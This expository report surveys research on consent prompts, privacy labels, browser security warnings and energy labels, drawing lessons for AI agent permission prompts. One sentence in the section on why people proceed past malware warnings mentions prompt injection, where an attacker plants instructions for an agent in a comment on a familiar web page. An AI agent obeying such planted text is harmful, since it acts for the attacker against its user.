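France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over its tracking prompt, App Tracking Transparency (ATT). *Targeted advertising*, the authority's summary of the decision, accepts the aim of ATT but criticises how Apple carried it out. Agreeing to the ATT prompt did not count as valid consent under French data protection law, so publishers also had to show their own consent dialog. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking, though one refusal was enough to block it. Apple asked for consent only once for its own personalised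 ads, and before iOS 15 it did not ask at all.

A second prompt lowers agreement even among people who want to agree. In a hypothetical case where each such person has a 90% chance of getting through one dialog without giving up or pressing the wrong button, 81% get through two, so the number of steps matters as well as the wording. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told the competition authority that a few changes would let the ATT alert collect the legally required consent by itself, while keeping refusal as simple as agreement.

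Italy's competition authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. Apple's alert alone did not satisfy European data protection law, so developers had to ask users twice (TechRepublic, *Apple Hit With $115M Fine by Italian Competition Authority*). The authority also faulted the design of the prompts for making it harder for rivals to obtain consent (Ferrari and Hirst, 2025, *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules*). Apple said it would appeal.

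Germany's Bundeskartellamt examined the wording most closely. Its preliminary view, according to PPC Land, was that the prompt for other companies steered users towards refusing, while Apple's own prompt steered them towards agreeing. The features responsible included a warning hand symbol, the term "app tracking" where Apple's used "personalised advertising", less space to explain the benefits, and the order of the buttons. Apple rejected this assessment but offered changes, which became binding in August 2026. The case ended without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law.

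The new German prompt drops the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and gives developers up to 4,000 characters for their explanation instead of one or two sentences. Andreas Mundt, the regulator's president, said the aim was a free and informed decision, not the highest possible consent rate. In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) argued that the old alert had warned people well and that the change weakens their protection.

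What developers did with the shorter text gives Reuter's worry some support. If most of them misused one or two sentences, 4,000 characters give them more room to do so. The regulator's objection is also reasonable. Browser makers use opinionated design to steer people away from attackers, and they gain little from doing so. But Apple competed for advertising with the companies whose requests it made unattractive. An agent vendor that shows stern prompts for other companies' tools and mild ones for its own would invite the same complaint.

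Apple announced in September 2026 that from iOS 27.2 only the new version of the prompt would be available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) describes Apple's sample screen, in which an app requests permission to "link your app activity with data from other companies' apps" and the buttons are "Allow" and "Reject". Opt-in rates in these countries could eventually show how much the old wording mattered, but they will be hard to interpret because the wording, the length of the explanation and the rules on asking again all change together.

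Under the new rules, apps anywhere in the European Union may ask again a year after the last answer. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no*, points out that apps in Germany may also show the new prompt once to people who refused the old one. The yearly rule applies whether someone agreed or refused, but in practice it mainly affects people who refused, because an app that already has permission has little reason to ask. Someone who has refused 30 apps could face 30 requests a year, unless they use the switch that stops apps from asking.

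### Privacy labels in the app stores

Four months before ATT took effect, Apple began requiring a privacy label on the App Store page of every new or updated app. The label sorts data into three groups: data used to track the user, data linked to the user's identity, and data not linked to it. Google added a Data safety section to its Play store in 2022, which covers what data an app collects and shares and how it secures that data. On both platforms, developers supply the information themselves, much as appliance makers declare their own energy grades.

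The idea had promising experimental support. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013) added a short "Privacy Facts" checklist to an app's page in a mock Android store. People saw it while comparing apps, before they reached Android's install screen. In a laboratory study with 20 people and an online experiment with 366, the checklist helped people choose apps that requested fewer permissions.

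Apple's label also appears before installation, but users have to scroll down the page to find it. Cranor and several colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022). The interviewees found the label's structure confusing and did not know some of its terms. They also had trouble connecting the label with their phones' permission settings, so someone who disliked what an app collected might not know what to do other than choose another app.

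Some evidence suggests that labels still affected the market. Bian, Ma and Tang, in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with the Android versions of the same apps. They estimated that weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14% after its label appeared, with larger falls for apps that collected more data. This effect is surprisingly large, given how easy the labels are to miss. The labels' effect is difficult to isolate, however, because they arrived amid heavy publicity about Apple's privacy changes, and ATT soon made it harder to advertise iPhone apps to new users.

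An inaccurate label can also send people to the wrong app. About a fifth of the apps that Kollnig and colleagues studied had labels stating that they collected no data. Around 80% of those apps contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a known tracking company the first time they ran. The second figure is stronger evidence, because a library can be present without collecting anything.

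Google's section had similar problems. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the Data safety entries of 40 popular apps with the apps' own privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. This comparison could not reveal data collection that a developer had left out of both. Some errors are probably unintentional. When Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps, the developers misread Apple's definitions and lost track of what data the third-party code in their apps collected.

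### The same risk at two moments

Apple's privacy label and the ATT alert both tell people about tracking across companies. The label appears while people can still choose a different app. The alert appears only after installation, but it blocks the screen until they respond, so far more people answer it than look at the label.

A false statement in the tracking prompt also has different consequences from one on the privacy label. If the user refuses tracking, the phone withholds the advertising identifier even when the developer's purpose string is misleading. But nothing on the phone corrects a label that omits tracking, and a careful reader who chose the app for its label is worse off than someone who never looked at it.

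The privacy label covers a much wider range of data than the tracking prompt, including the email addresses and locations that many people wrongly thought they had protected by pressing "Ask App Not to Track". A label for an agent could similarly cover risks that no single prompt would show, such as how long the vendor keeps a user's messages. Someone other than the vendor would have to check that the label is accurate.

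## Browser warnings: wording, design and repetition

Browser researchers have often been able to isolate the effect of a warning's wording, which the phone studies could seldom do for prompts. They can do this because Chrome and Firefox record how consenting users respond to warnings, and the browsers' makers can show different versions to randomly chosen groups. Much of this research concerns certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm that it has reached the right website.

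### What a certificate warning means

When a browser opens a page over HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, it encrypts the traffic and checks that the server belongs to the site the user asked for. Without the check, encryption would not stop an attacker who controls a café's Wi-Fi from posing as a bank's server, decrypting everything a customer sends and passing it on to the real bank. The check relies on a certificate, a digital document in which a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. If the certificate fails the check, the browser stops loading the page and shows a full-page warning, which researchers call an SSL warning after an early version of the encryption protocol.

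Some of these warnings have signalled real attacks. *Improving SSL Warnings* mentions an alleged attack by Syria's telecom ministry on Facebook users, and attacks on Google and GitHub users in China. But the same warning appears when a site's owner has let a certificate expire, used one issued for a different web address or created one without a certification authority. Wi-Fi login pages can trigger it too. One study cited by Akhawe and Felt found that configuration mistakes caused false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL.

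Because attacks are rare, even a check that never misses one produces mostly false alarms. To take invented numbers, if attackers interfere with 10 connections in a million and another 5,000 reach badly configured sites, the browser warns 5,010 times, and the share of warnings that concern an attack is

10 / 5,010 ≈ 0.2%.

A user who always clicks through will be right 499 times out of 500.

To judge a browser warning well, a user has to know what makes an attack likely. The attacker sits somewhere between the computer and the website, so the user has to decide whether to trust the network rather than whether the site is honest. It also matters who runs the site. Banks rarely misconfigure their certificates, so a warning on a bank's site is more alarming than one on a hobby forum. But in an earlier interview study, six people without technical expertise thought they could ignore warnings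 on banking sites because banks have good security.

Browser makers sometimes use warnings to make site owners change something. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will show a full-page warning from 15 March 2027 on any site whose certificate depends on an authority using a particular older type of key. This is part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Site owners can avoid the warning by replacing their certificates before then. If many do not, their visitors will see warnings when nobody is attacking them, and may trust later warnings less.

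### In the laboratory and in the field

Early laboratory studies suggested that certificate warnings hardly worked. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them warnings as they did so. On their bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a more elaborate one. The rates were slightly higher on a university library's website, where less was at stake.

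When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group, 80% of participants using Firefox 3.5 and 72% of those using Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning on their bank's site. But more than 40% said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. A 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues also suggests that experimental conditions can make people more likely to click through. Of its 57 participants, 53% clicked through a warning while logging in to a bank, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords instead of playing a role did so.

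Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by counting what people did on their own computers. In May and June 2013 they collected 25.4 million responses to warnings from users of Chrome and Firefox who had agreed to share usage data. The click-through rates varied widely:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
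| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings, which suggests that people don't ignore them all. The figures may overstate how often people click through, since those who volunteer their data could be less worried about security than others. The Firefox certificate figure is the least certain because it is based on about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing an unreleased version, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome.

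Part of the 37-point gap between the two certificate warnings came from how each browser handled repeat visits. Firefox saved a user's decision to proceed and did not warn about that certificate again, while Chrome warned every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one badly configured site and proceeds to a second one nine times. This user clicks through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome. Comparing approval rates for two agents would be misleading in the same way if only one of them saved the user's answers.

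Chrome also did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal and Google's own, so the warnings they could bypass appeared on less sensitive sites, where people are more willing to proceed. The researchers estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

Of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. Hardly anyone sought more information. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details.

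At least some people paid attention to the warnings, though. Chrome described the specific fault in the main text of its warning, and users clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted authority but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. An expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work. Firefox gave the same information only in a second dialog, after the user had started to proceed, and the type of fault made little difference to how often users continued. The fact most relevant to a decision evidently has to be on the first screen. In an agent's prompt, that could be the amount of money or the recipient of a message.

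Users likely to have more technical skill, such as those running Linux or test versions of the browsers, often clicked through warnings more than others did. For instance, 55% of people using Chrome's daily test version bypassed the malware warning. Such users may be more confident in their computers or may dislike a warning's tone, and the data cannot show whether their confidence was justified. Developers were among the first people to supervise AI agents, and their expertise may not make them careful with prompts.

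### Pictures, clicks and buttons

Google wanted to know why Firefox's certificate warning deterred more people than Chrome's did. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, describes a ten-day field experiment from August 2013. Chrome randomly assigned some of its users to the standard warning or one of six alternatives, and the researchers recorded 130,754 responses.

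Three of the alternatives added a picture to Chrome's standard warning. Earlier psychological research had found that people cooperate more when they see an image of watching eyes, so the researchers tried a policeman and a criminal who both stared at the user, with a traffic light for comparison. The pictures barely changed the click-through rate, which was 67.9% for the standard warning, 68.9% with the policeman, 66.5% with the criminal and 68.8% with the traffic light.

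A copy of Firefox's warning did better, at 56.1%. Removing its picture of a human figure or restyling it in Google's colours changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. An extra click seems to deter people only if it makes them think again. The copy required two clicks to proceed instead of one, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. The real Firefox had a third step, a dialog with more technical information, and 15% turned back at that point.

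From these figures, Felt and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between the browsers came from design. Copying the warning lowered the rate by about 12 points. If 15% of the remaining 56.1% had also turned back at a third step, that would have added about 8 points:

(67.9 − 56.1) + 0.15 × 56.1 ≈ 20.

Design therefore explained between 12 and 20 of the 37 points. The rest must have come from other differences, such as how each browser handled repeat visits and who used it.

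### Clearer words and a bigger button

The experiment had ruled out pictures, colours and a simple extra click, leaving the text, the layout and the default button. Google's next redesign changed all three. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) tested the new text separately from the new look, so we can tell which made the difference.

The old warning described the server's certificate as coming from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". The new one had the title "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. It required about a sixth-grade reading level instead of an eleventh-grade one.

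The researchers tested the text by asking people a single question, which they could answer instead of paying to read an article on a news site or similar page. They collected 7,537 responses, covering the new text and the texts of four existing browser warnings. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. With the new text, 49% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 38% for Chrome's old text. Since there were only two answers, readers of even the best of the five texts did no better than guessing.

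Another question asked what a hacker could see if the warning appeared on the Bank of America website. Only 18% of those who saw the new text chose bank statements, while 65% thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. Respondents did better on false alarms. On average, they thought an attack was more likely to succeed while someone was paying bills than watching films, whichever text they saw.

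The researchers had followed the standard advice on writing warnings but found that its recommendations conflicted, because a brief text without technical terms cannot also be specific and complete. They had chosen brevity, and suggested that a longer or more technical text might have worked better.

The adherence experiment ran for a month in the summer of 2014 on pre-release versions of Chrome. Users saw one of four warnings:

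| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and adding the new design raised it by another 26 points. In the old design, the buttons for proceeding and for turning back looked equally important. The new one had a bright blue button for returning to safety, and users who wanted to proceed had to click a grey link labelled "Advanced" and then another link. The researchers called this approach "opinionated design".

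After the new warning came out in Chrome 37, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Novelty therefore probably doesn't explain much of the improvement. Most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new design.

### Steering without informing

One objection to opinionated design is that it steers people without informing them. The researchers took this seriously. Comprehension had been their main goal, and they turned to adherence only as a substitute. They also worried that some people would miss the "Advanced" link, conclude that they could not proceed and open the site in another browser. They could not measure this directly, so they watched Chrome's help centre for complaints and found none from users who could not find the link.

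The design also discourages people from visiting harmless sites. The researchers could not tell which warnings came from attacks. In the invented example of 5,010 warnings and 10 attacks, if the design affects everyone equally, raising adherence from 30.9% to 58.3% protects people from about three more attacks but turns them away from harmless sites about 1,370 more times. That may still be worthwhile, since an attacker can steal someone's bank password, while an abandoned visit usually does little harm. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how these harms compare, not on the adherence rate. A wrong refusal by an agent can do more harm than an abandoned visit, because the user may have to do the task by hand.

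Browsers could stop users from clicking through warnings by removing the option to proceed. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues explain in *Your Reputation Precedes You* why Chrome kept the option even for malware warnings, which are almost always correct. A determined user might switch off the protection altogether and be unprotected in future, or open the site in another browser that does not block it. Similarly, a user who runs into a hard limit on one agent could switch to another that lacks it.

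### Why people proceed

Usage data show what people did but not why. Akhawe and Felt recommended studying the reasons through experience sampling, in which participants answer short questions about events in their daily lives soon after they happen. Researchers could install a browser extension that detects when a participant encounters a real warning, records the response and displays a brief survey. Participants may become more careful if they know what the study is about, so Akhawe and Felt suggested disguising its purpose by also asking about other browser topics.

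Malkin and Egelman later used experience sampling in their large survey of browser users. The method records people's reasons while they still remember them, and for decisions with something at stake, which researchers can rarely arrange in a laboratory. It cannot show whether the warning was correct, and people may invent a sensible reason for a click they made without thinking.

Familiarity with a site often leads people to bypass certificate warnings, and it has a similar effect on malware warnings. Almuhimedi and colleagues examined 3.9 million malware warnings that Chrome users saw in early 2014. People clicked through 25.4% of the warnings about sites in their browsing history, compared with 13.1% of the warnings about sites that weren't. The true difference may be larger, because someone who has cleared their history or uses several devices can look like a new visitor.

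The researchers also described hypothetical warnings to 1,397 online workers. Many thought a warning about a well-known site was probably a mistake, because such a site was unlikely to contain malware. They did not seem to realise that attackers can break into a reputable site and temporarily spread malware from it. Prompt injection exploits the same kind of trust, since an attacker can plant instructions for an agent in a comment on a familiar page.

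Outside information can overcome this trust. In February 2013, attackers compromised an advertising network, and Chrome began showing malware warnings on sites such as YouTube and ABC News. News outlets reported the incident and advised people to heed the warnings. The overall click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%, although one would expect it to rise with such familiar sites, and it returned to 15% once these warnings were gone. On ordinary days, the rate for familiar sites ranged from 16% to 54% within four weeks, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

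### What repetition does

In the 2013 field data, Chrome users clicked through the most common type of certificate error most often and fastest. They clicked through half of these warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates, the least common of the three main types. Habituation could explain this, but so could differences in what the errors mean. Experiments can separate the two explanations by showing people the same dialog repeatedly.

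In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested "attractors", changes to a dialog that direct attention to the information that matters most for the decision. Some were purely visual, such as highlighting, while others also temporarily blocked the risky option. In two experiments, participants had to decide whether to install software, and those who saw attractors that blocked the risky option were less likely to ignore signs that the software might be harmful.

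In a third experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times. One text field was irrelevant at first but later changed to show something they needed to know. Participants whose dialog had held back the risky option were two to three times as likely as the control group to make an informed decision.

Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times before the change, so it could not show how much repetition had reduced their attention. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that saw only a few repetitions. With a plain dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of participants who responded to the change to about a third. Some attractors also lost part of their effect. The two that stayed effective despite repetition made people interact with the text field, so they could not answer without attending to it.

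This protection takes time and effort at every prompt. An agent could reasonably make its user type the amount before a large bank transfer. If it required similar typing for every calendar entry, people would soon look for a way to switch the requirement off.

Changing a warning's appearance takes less effort from the user. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they repeatedly viewed security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and continued to fall, but it fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. Anthony Vance, one of the researchers, told a 2017 security conference that security interfaces should work with the brain and not against it (CIO, 2017). The variations he tried included warnings that moved or zoomed, according to Pindrop, a voice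 security company.

A drop in brain activity does not prove that people make worse decisions, and a scanning session is short. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues therefore scanned participants on each day of a working week and ran a separate three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially over the three weeks. It fell less, and remained higher at the end, among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Developers supervising a coding agent show a similar decline within a single session.

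Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation but does not stop it. It may also make a genuine warning harder to recognise, which would help anyone trying to forge one. Habituation can spread from routine notifications to security warnings, so a person who dismisses notifications all day may pay less attention to a rare warning that resembles them. The effectiveness of even a well-designed dialog therefore still depends on how many others the user sees.

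Vance worked with Chrome engineers to find better moments for security messages, such as after a video ended or while a page was loading. People were significantly less likely to ignore a message at those times because they were not in the middle of something else. An agent could likewise hold its less urgent questions until the user reaches a natural break.

### Making warnings rare

In October 2026 Google made Chrome ask permission before it opens a public website over HTTP, the older, unencrypted protocol. Anyone on the path between the user and such a site can read or alter the traffic. Chrome had long marked these pages with a small "Not Secure" label in the address bar. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, give three reasons why the label was not enough. People can overlook it, it appears only after the browser has exposed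 their data, and it never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to a secure page.

The new warning avoids all three problems, but it could easily have appeared often enough to be a nuisance. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a warning on every insecure visit would have interrupted roughly one page in 50. Someone who opens 100 pages a day would have seen about 14 warnings a week. Google reduced that number in several ways.

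Google waited for most websites to become secure. Around 2015, 30% to 45% of the pages people opened in Chrome used HTTPS, and by about 2020 the share had reached 95% to 99%. Google also contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining insecure traffic. Many of them still used HTTP only because nobody there had given any attention to switching.

Google then left out private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Owners of such devices have difficulty getting a certificate, and an attacker would have to be on the same local network. Excluding private addresses raises the secure share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. These visits carry some risk, but warnings about them would have made up a large part of the interruptions.

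Finally, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*, Chrome stores the user's decision for 15 days and restarts that period at each visit, so a person who uses a site regularly may see the warning only once. The drawback is similar to that of Android's rule. Someone who approves a site at home may later open it on airport Wi-Fi, where an attack is more likely, without seeing another warning.

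Google tested the setting on a small percentage of users before making it the default. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google planned to turn the warning on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode, and in October, with version 154, for everyone else. On 21 October 2026 DeBlasio and colleagues announced that the warning was on by default for all users.

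Early figures from the rollout suggest that the warnings are rarer than in the test. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see none in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. The rates on phones are lower still. People who dislike the warning can disable it in the settings, although Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, sees no good reason to. These figures measure only how often the warning interrupts people. Judging its benefit would also require knowing how many people turn back and how many of those would otherwise have come to harm.

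Most of the work that made the warning bearable happened outside the dialog, and website owners did much of it. Makers of agents could likewise start by removing the causes of unnecessary prompts, for example by giving an agent a copy of a folder to work on instead of the original. They could then decide how to word the prompts that remain.

### Quieter prompts

Sometimes a browser can predict that the user will refuse a permission request. Websites must ask permission before they send notifications. Bilogrevic and colleagues reported in *"Shhh...be quiet!"* (2021) that these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. Users granted only 10% of them on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones.

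Chrome introduced a quieter notification prompt for people who had repeatedly refused such requests and for sites where most visitors refused. The browser shows a small sign that it has blocked notifications, which users can click to allow them, instead of opening a dialog over the page. In an experiment with more than 40 million users, the quieter prompt reduced unnecessary actions on prompts by up to 30%, while the rate at which people granted permission changed by less than 5%.

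*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach et al., 2024) describes a later system in which a model on the user's device predicts whether the user is likely to grant a request. If a grant is very unlikely, Chrome shows the quiet version of the prompt. Users granted fewer than 1% of the requests quieted this way, but that figure may overstate the model's accuracy because a quiet prompt is easier to miss, which itself makes a grant less likely. The researchers also surveyed about 13,000 people in 156 countries. Most respondents were not very uneasy about the quieting, and they often found it helpful.

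Quieting works well for notifications because the browser can safely default to no. If the prediction is wrong, the user misses some messages from a website and can still allow them later. The earlier proposal to predict Android users' answers was riskier because the system would also have granted access to sensitive data based on its predictions. An agent's requests are harder to quiet because its user will approve most of them. Silently refusing a necessary action would stall the task, and silently approving requests could let through the rare action that the user would have refused.

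## Energy labels, and graded security labels for connected devices

People see an energy label, like an app store's privacy label, while they can still choose a different product, but the energy label reduces the main finding to a single letter. Governments have required energy labels on household appliances for decades, and sales records show what people bought before and after the labels changed. This is the longest record of how buyers and manufacturers respond to a graded label, which makes it useful to anyone considering a safety grade for AI agents.

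### How a refrigerator gets its grade

In the European Union, a refrigerator's grade depends on how much electricity it uses compared with a reference value for its type and size. The test takes place with the refrigerator empty, at room temperatures of 16°C and 32°C. Multiplying the average consumption over 24 hours by 365 gives the annual figure, and the energy efficiency index (EEI) is

EEI = 100 × annual consumption / reference consumption.

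A lower index is better. *How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) lists the thresholds that have applied since 2021. An index below 41 earns an A, and the other grades begin at 41 (B), 51 (C), 64 (D), 80 (E), 100 (F) and 125 (G).

Because the reference value rises with size, a better letter does not always mean a lower electricity bill. A large refrigerator that uses 240 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year against a reference value of 300 has an index of 80 and gets an E. A small one that uses 110 kWh against a reference value of 100 has an index of 110 and gets an F, although it uses less than half as much electricity. The label also shows annual consumption, but in smaller type than the letter. A grade that compared AI agents only with others of the same kind could mislead people in a similar way. A coding agent that can run any command might get a better letter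 than a calendar assistant that can do little harm.

Refrigerators have carried grades since 1995, at first from A to G. As they became more efficient, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ on top instead of moving the thresholds. *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021) describes how minimum standards meanwhile removed the least efficient models until, after 2014, shops could sell only refrigerators graded A+ or better. The label still showed the empty grades from A to D, and every refrigerator on sale had a green bar. A buyer could easily mistake A+, the worst grade available, for an excellent one.

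On 1 March 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G with stricter thresholds. It left the A grade empty at first to give manufacturers something to aim for. A refrigerator that had been A+++ could become a B, a C or an F without any change to the appliance. Shops had 14 working days to replace the old labels.

### What people say and what they buy

The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of people said the energy label directly influenced which home appliances they bought. In a separate survey for the report, about 90% of people who had recently bought large kitchen and laundry appliances and had seen the label said they had used it.

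These answers show that people know and approve of the label, but they don't show how much electricity it saves. Someone who glanced at the letter and then bought the cheapest model can honestly report having used the label. Knowing the label and acting on it also seem to depend on different factors. *Socioeconomic Determinants of Awareness of Energy Labels*, by Barahona-Varon, Doganoglu and Grzybowski, used survey data from 27,438 people and found that personal characteristics had a stronger effect on whether labels influenced purchases than on whether people were aware of them.

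Choice experiments come a little closer to behaviour. In 2018, Faure and colleagues asked 1,099 German adults to imagine that their refrigerator had broken down and to choose between pairs of replacements that differed in price, size, warranty, customer rating and energy grade. One group saw the old grades, another saw the new ones, and a third saw both. Participants were willing to pay about €331 more for an A+++ than for an A+, and about €564 more when the new label showed those grades as B and G. The researchers estimated that, at typical market prices, the new label would raise the share of people choosing the top grade from 37% to 53%. Showing both labels together produced no gain, perhaps because people disregarded information that seemed inconsistent.

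The European Commission says this result comes from research based on actual market data, but the choices were hypothetical and predated the new label by more than two years.

Real purchases changed differently. *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary results from nine online retailers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. The clearest effect was on models with the two worst grades, F and G, which had a plus sign in their grade on the old label. Their share of purchases fell by about 10 percentage points after the change. The shares for E and for A to D rose, but neither increase was statistically significant.

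The study compares sales before and after the change, without a group of shoppers who kept the old label. Pandemic lockdowns may also have changed who bought refrigerators online. The sales data did not include the label each buyer saw, so the researchers used archived web pages to estimate when retailers switched labels and left out a 12-week transition period.

### A new label or a ban

A 10-point shift away from the worst grades saves little electricity if most buyers move up by only one grade. Doganoglu and colleagues used monthly refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland between 2019 and 2022 to estimate the savings. After adjusting for size and other features, they found that the average consumption of the refrigerators sold fell by 3.3% to 4.2% from March 2021 to December 2022. They do not attribute this fall to the label, since stricter minimum standards took effect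 on the same day as the label.

To isolate the label's effect, they built a model of the market. Each potential buyer in the model looks at the refrigerators on sale and picks the one worth most to them, or buys none. What a refrigerator is worth depends on its size, brand and features, its price, and the electricity the buyer expects to pay for over 15 years. The researchers assume that buyers don't know each model's exact consumption and go by the average for its grade. A new letter therefore changes the running cost that a buyer expects, even though the refrigerator is the same. Leaving out random differences in taste, the model is

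value = features − α × (price + γ × expected electricity cost).

Here α measures how much buyers dislike paying, and γ measures how much a euro of future electricity counts compared with a euro of the price. If γ is 1, buyers take running costs fully into account, and if it is 0, they ignore them. The researchers estimated both from how sales varied with prices and grades.

In Belgium, γ rose from 0.34 under the old label to 0.47 under the new one. A Belgian buyer thus valued a refrigerator's €200 saving in electricity at €68 before the change and €94 after it. The estimate also rose in France (0.38 to 0.42) and Germany (0.55 to 0.60), but fell slightly in Poland (0.82 to 0.79), where buyers already gave the most weight to running costs.

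The model also includes manufacturers, who set prices to maximize their profits given what their rivals charge. The researchers used it to simulate how sales and prices would respond to different policies. They first put the new labels on the refrigerators on sale in February 2021, a month before the real change. In another simulation, they replaced every refrigerator graded F or G with an otherwise identical E-rated one that cost more to make. They also tried a "feebate", which charges buyers of refrigerators with high running costs and uses the money for discounts on the others. The table shows how much each policy reduced the average energy consumption of the refrigerators sold.

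| Country | New label | Feebate | Ban on F and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| France | 0.7% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| Germany | 2.2% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 1.8% | 13.5% |

The ban saved 4 to 22 times as much electricity as the label, but it raised average prices by 6.4% to 9.4%. The feebate left prices almost unchanged. The feebate in the table corrects only for buyers' neglect of running costs. A higher charge that also covered the harm from carbon emissions would have saved 3.2% to 6.0% of electricity.

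The comparison between the ban and the label is not entirely even. The ban covered the two lowest grades, which made up 42% of sales in Germany and 74% in France in March 2021. Manufacturers also had to improve their products in the ban simulation, while the range of products stayed fixed in the label simulation. A label that leads manufacturers to build better refrigerators would save more over time than these figures suggest. The label simulation also replaced one label with another, so it does not show what would happen without a label.

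An estimate that the European Commission cites is more favourable to labels. It attributes about 27% of the savings on household energy bills to labels and most of the rest to minimum standards, which require nothing of the buyer.

Economists disagree about who gains from a ban on inefficient appliances. Doganoglu and colleagues cite a study of eight European countries by Guetlein and colleagues, which found that removing inefficient refrigerators would do the most harm to people who know little about energy, though not necessarily to those with low incomes. They also cite a study of American refrigerator sales by Houde and Myers, which found that a minimum standard left people better off overall than a tax with the same environmental benefit.

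For agents, the closest equivalent to a ban is a hard limit or a security requirement that every product must meet. Either would reduce usefulness more than it would raise prices. The refrigerator estimates suggest that a vendor who can fix a serious weakness in every preset should do that first, and use labels for differences that users might reasonably want to choose between.

### Paying for the letter

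Grades are popular partly because they save people from comparing numbers. In *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, Andor, Gerster and Sommer (2016) tested what people overlook as a result. They showed about 5,000 German household heads pairs of refrigerators and asked which they would buy.

In one pair of refrigerators, the A++ model cost €30 more than the A+ model and used 153 kWh a year instead of 154. Saving one kWh a year is worth about €4 over a refrigerator's 14-year expected life, yet 65% of participants chose the A++. Some may have assumed that a better grade meant a better refrigerator in other ways. But people who did not know the price of electricity were about 5 percentage points more likely to pay for the better grade, while supporters of Germany's green party were not significantly more likely to. This suggests that many participants used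 the grade as a shortcut, not mainly to express concern for the environment.

One randomly chosen group also saw each refrigerator's annual running cost, which was €43 for both models in this pair. In that group, 61% still paid €30 more for the refrigerator with the better letter, compared with 66% of those who saw no running costs.

Showing running costs helped more when two refrigerators had the same grade but different consumption. In one such pair, the more efficient model cost €70 more and used 40 kWh less a year, which would save its owner about €160 over 14 years. Showing the running costs raised the share choosing that model from 71% to 78%. In more typical pairs, where the efficient model also had the better grade, adding running costs raised its share by about 3 points. Adding a picture, the noise level and the storage volumes lowered its share by about 2 points, so even harmless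 extra details can distract buyers from energy use.

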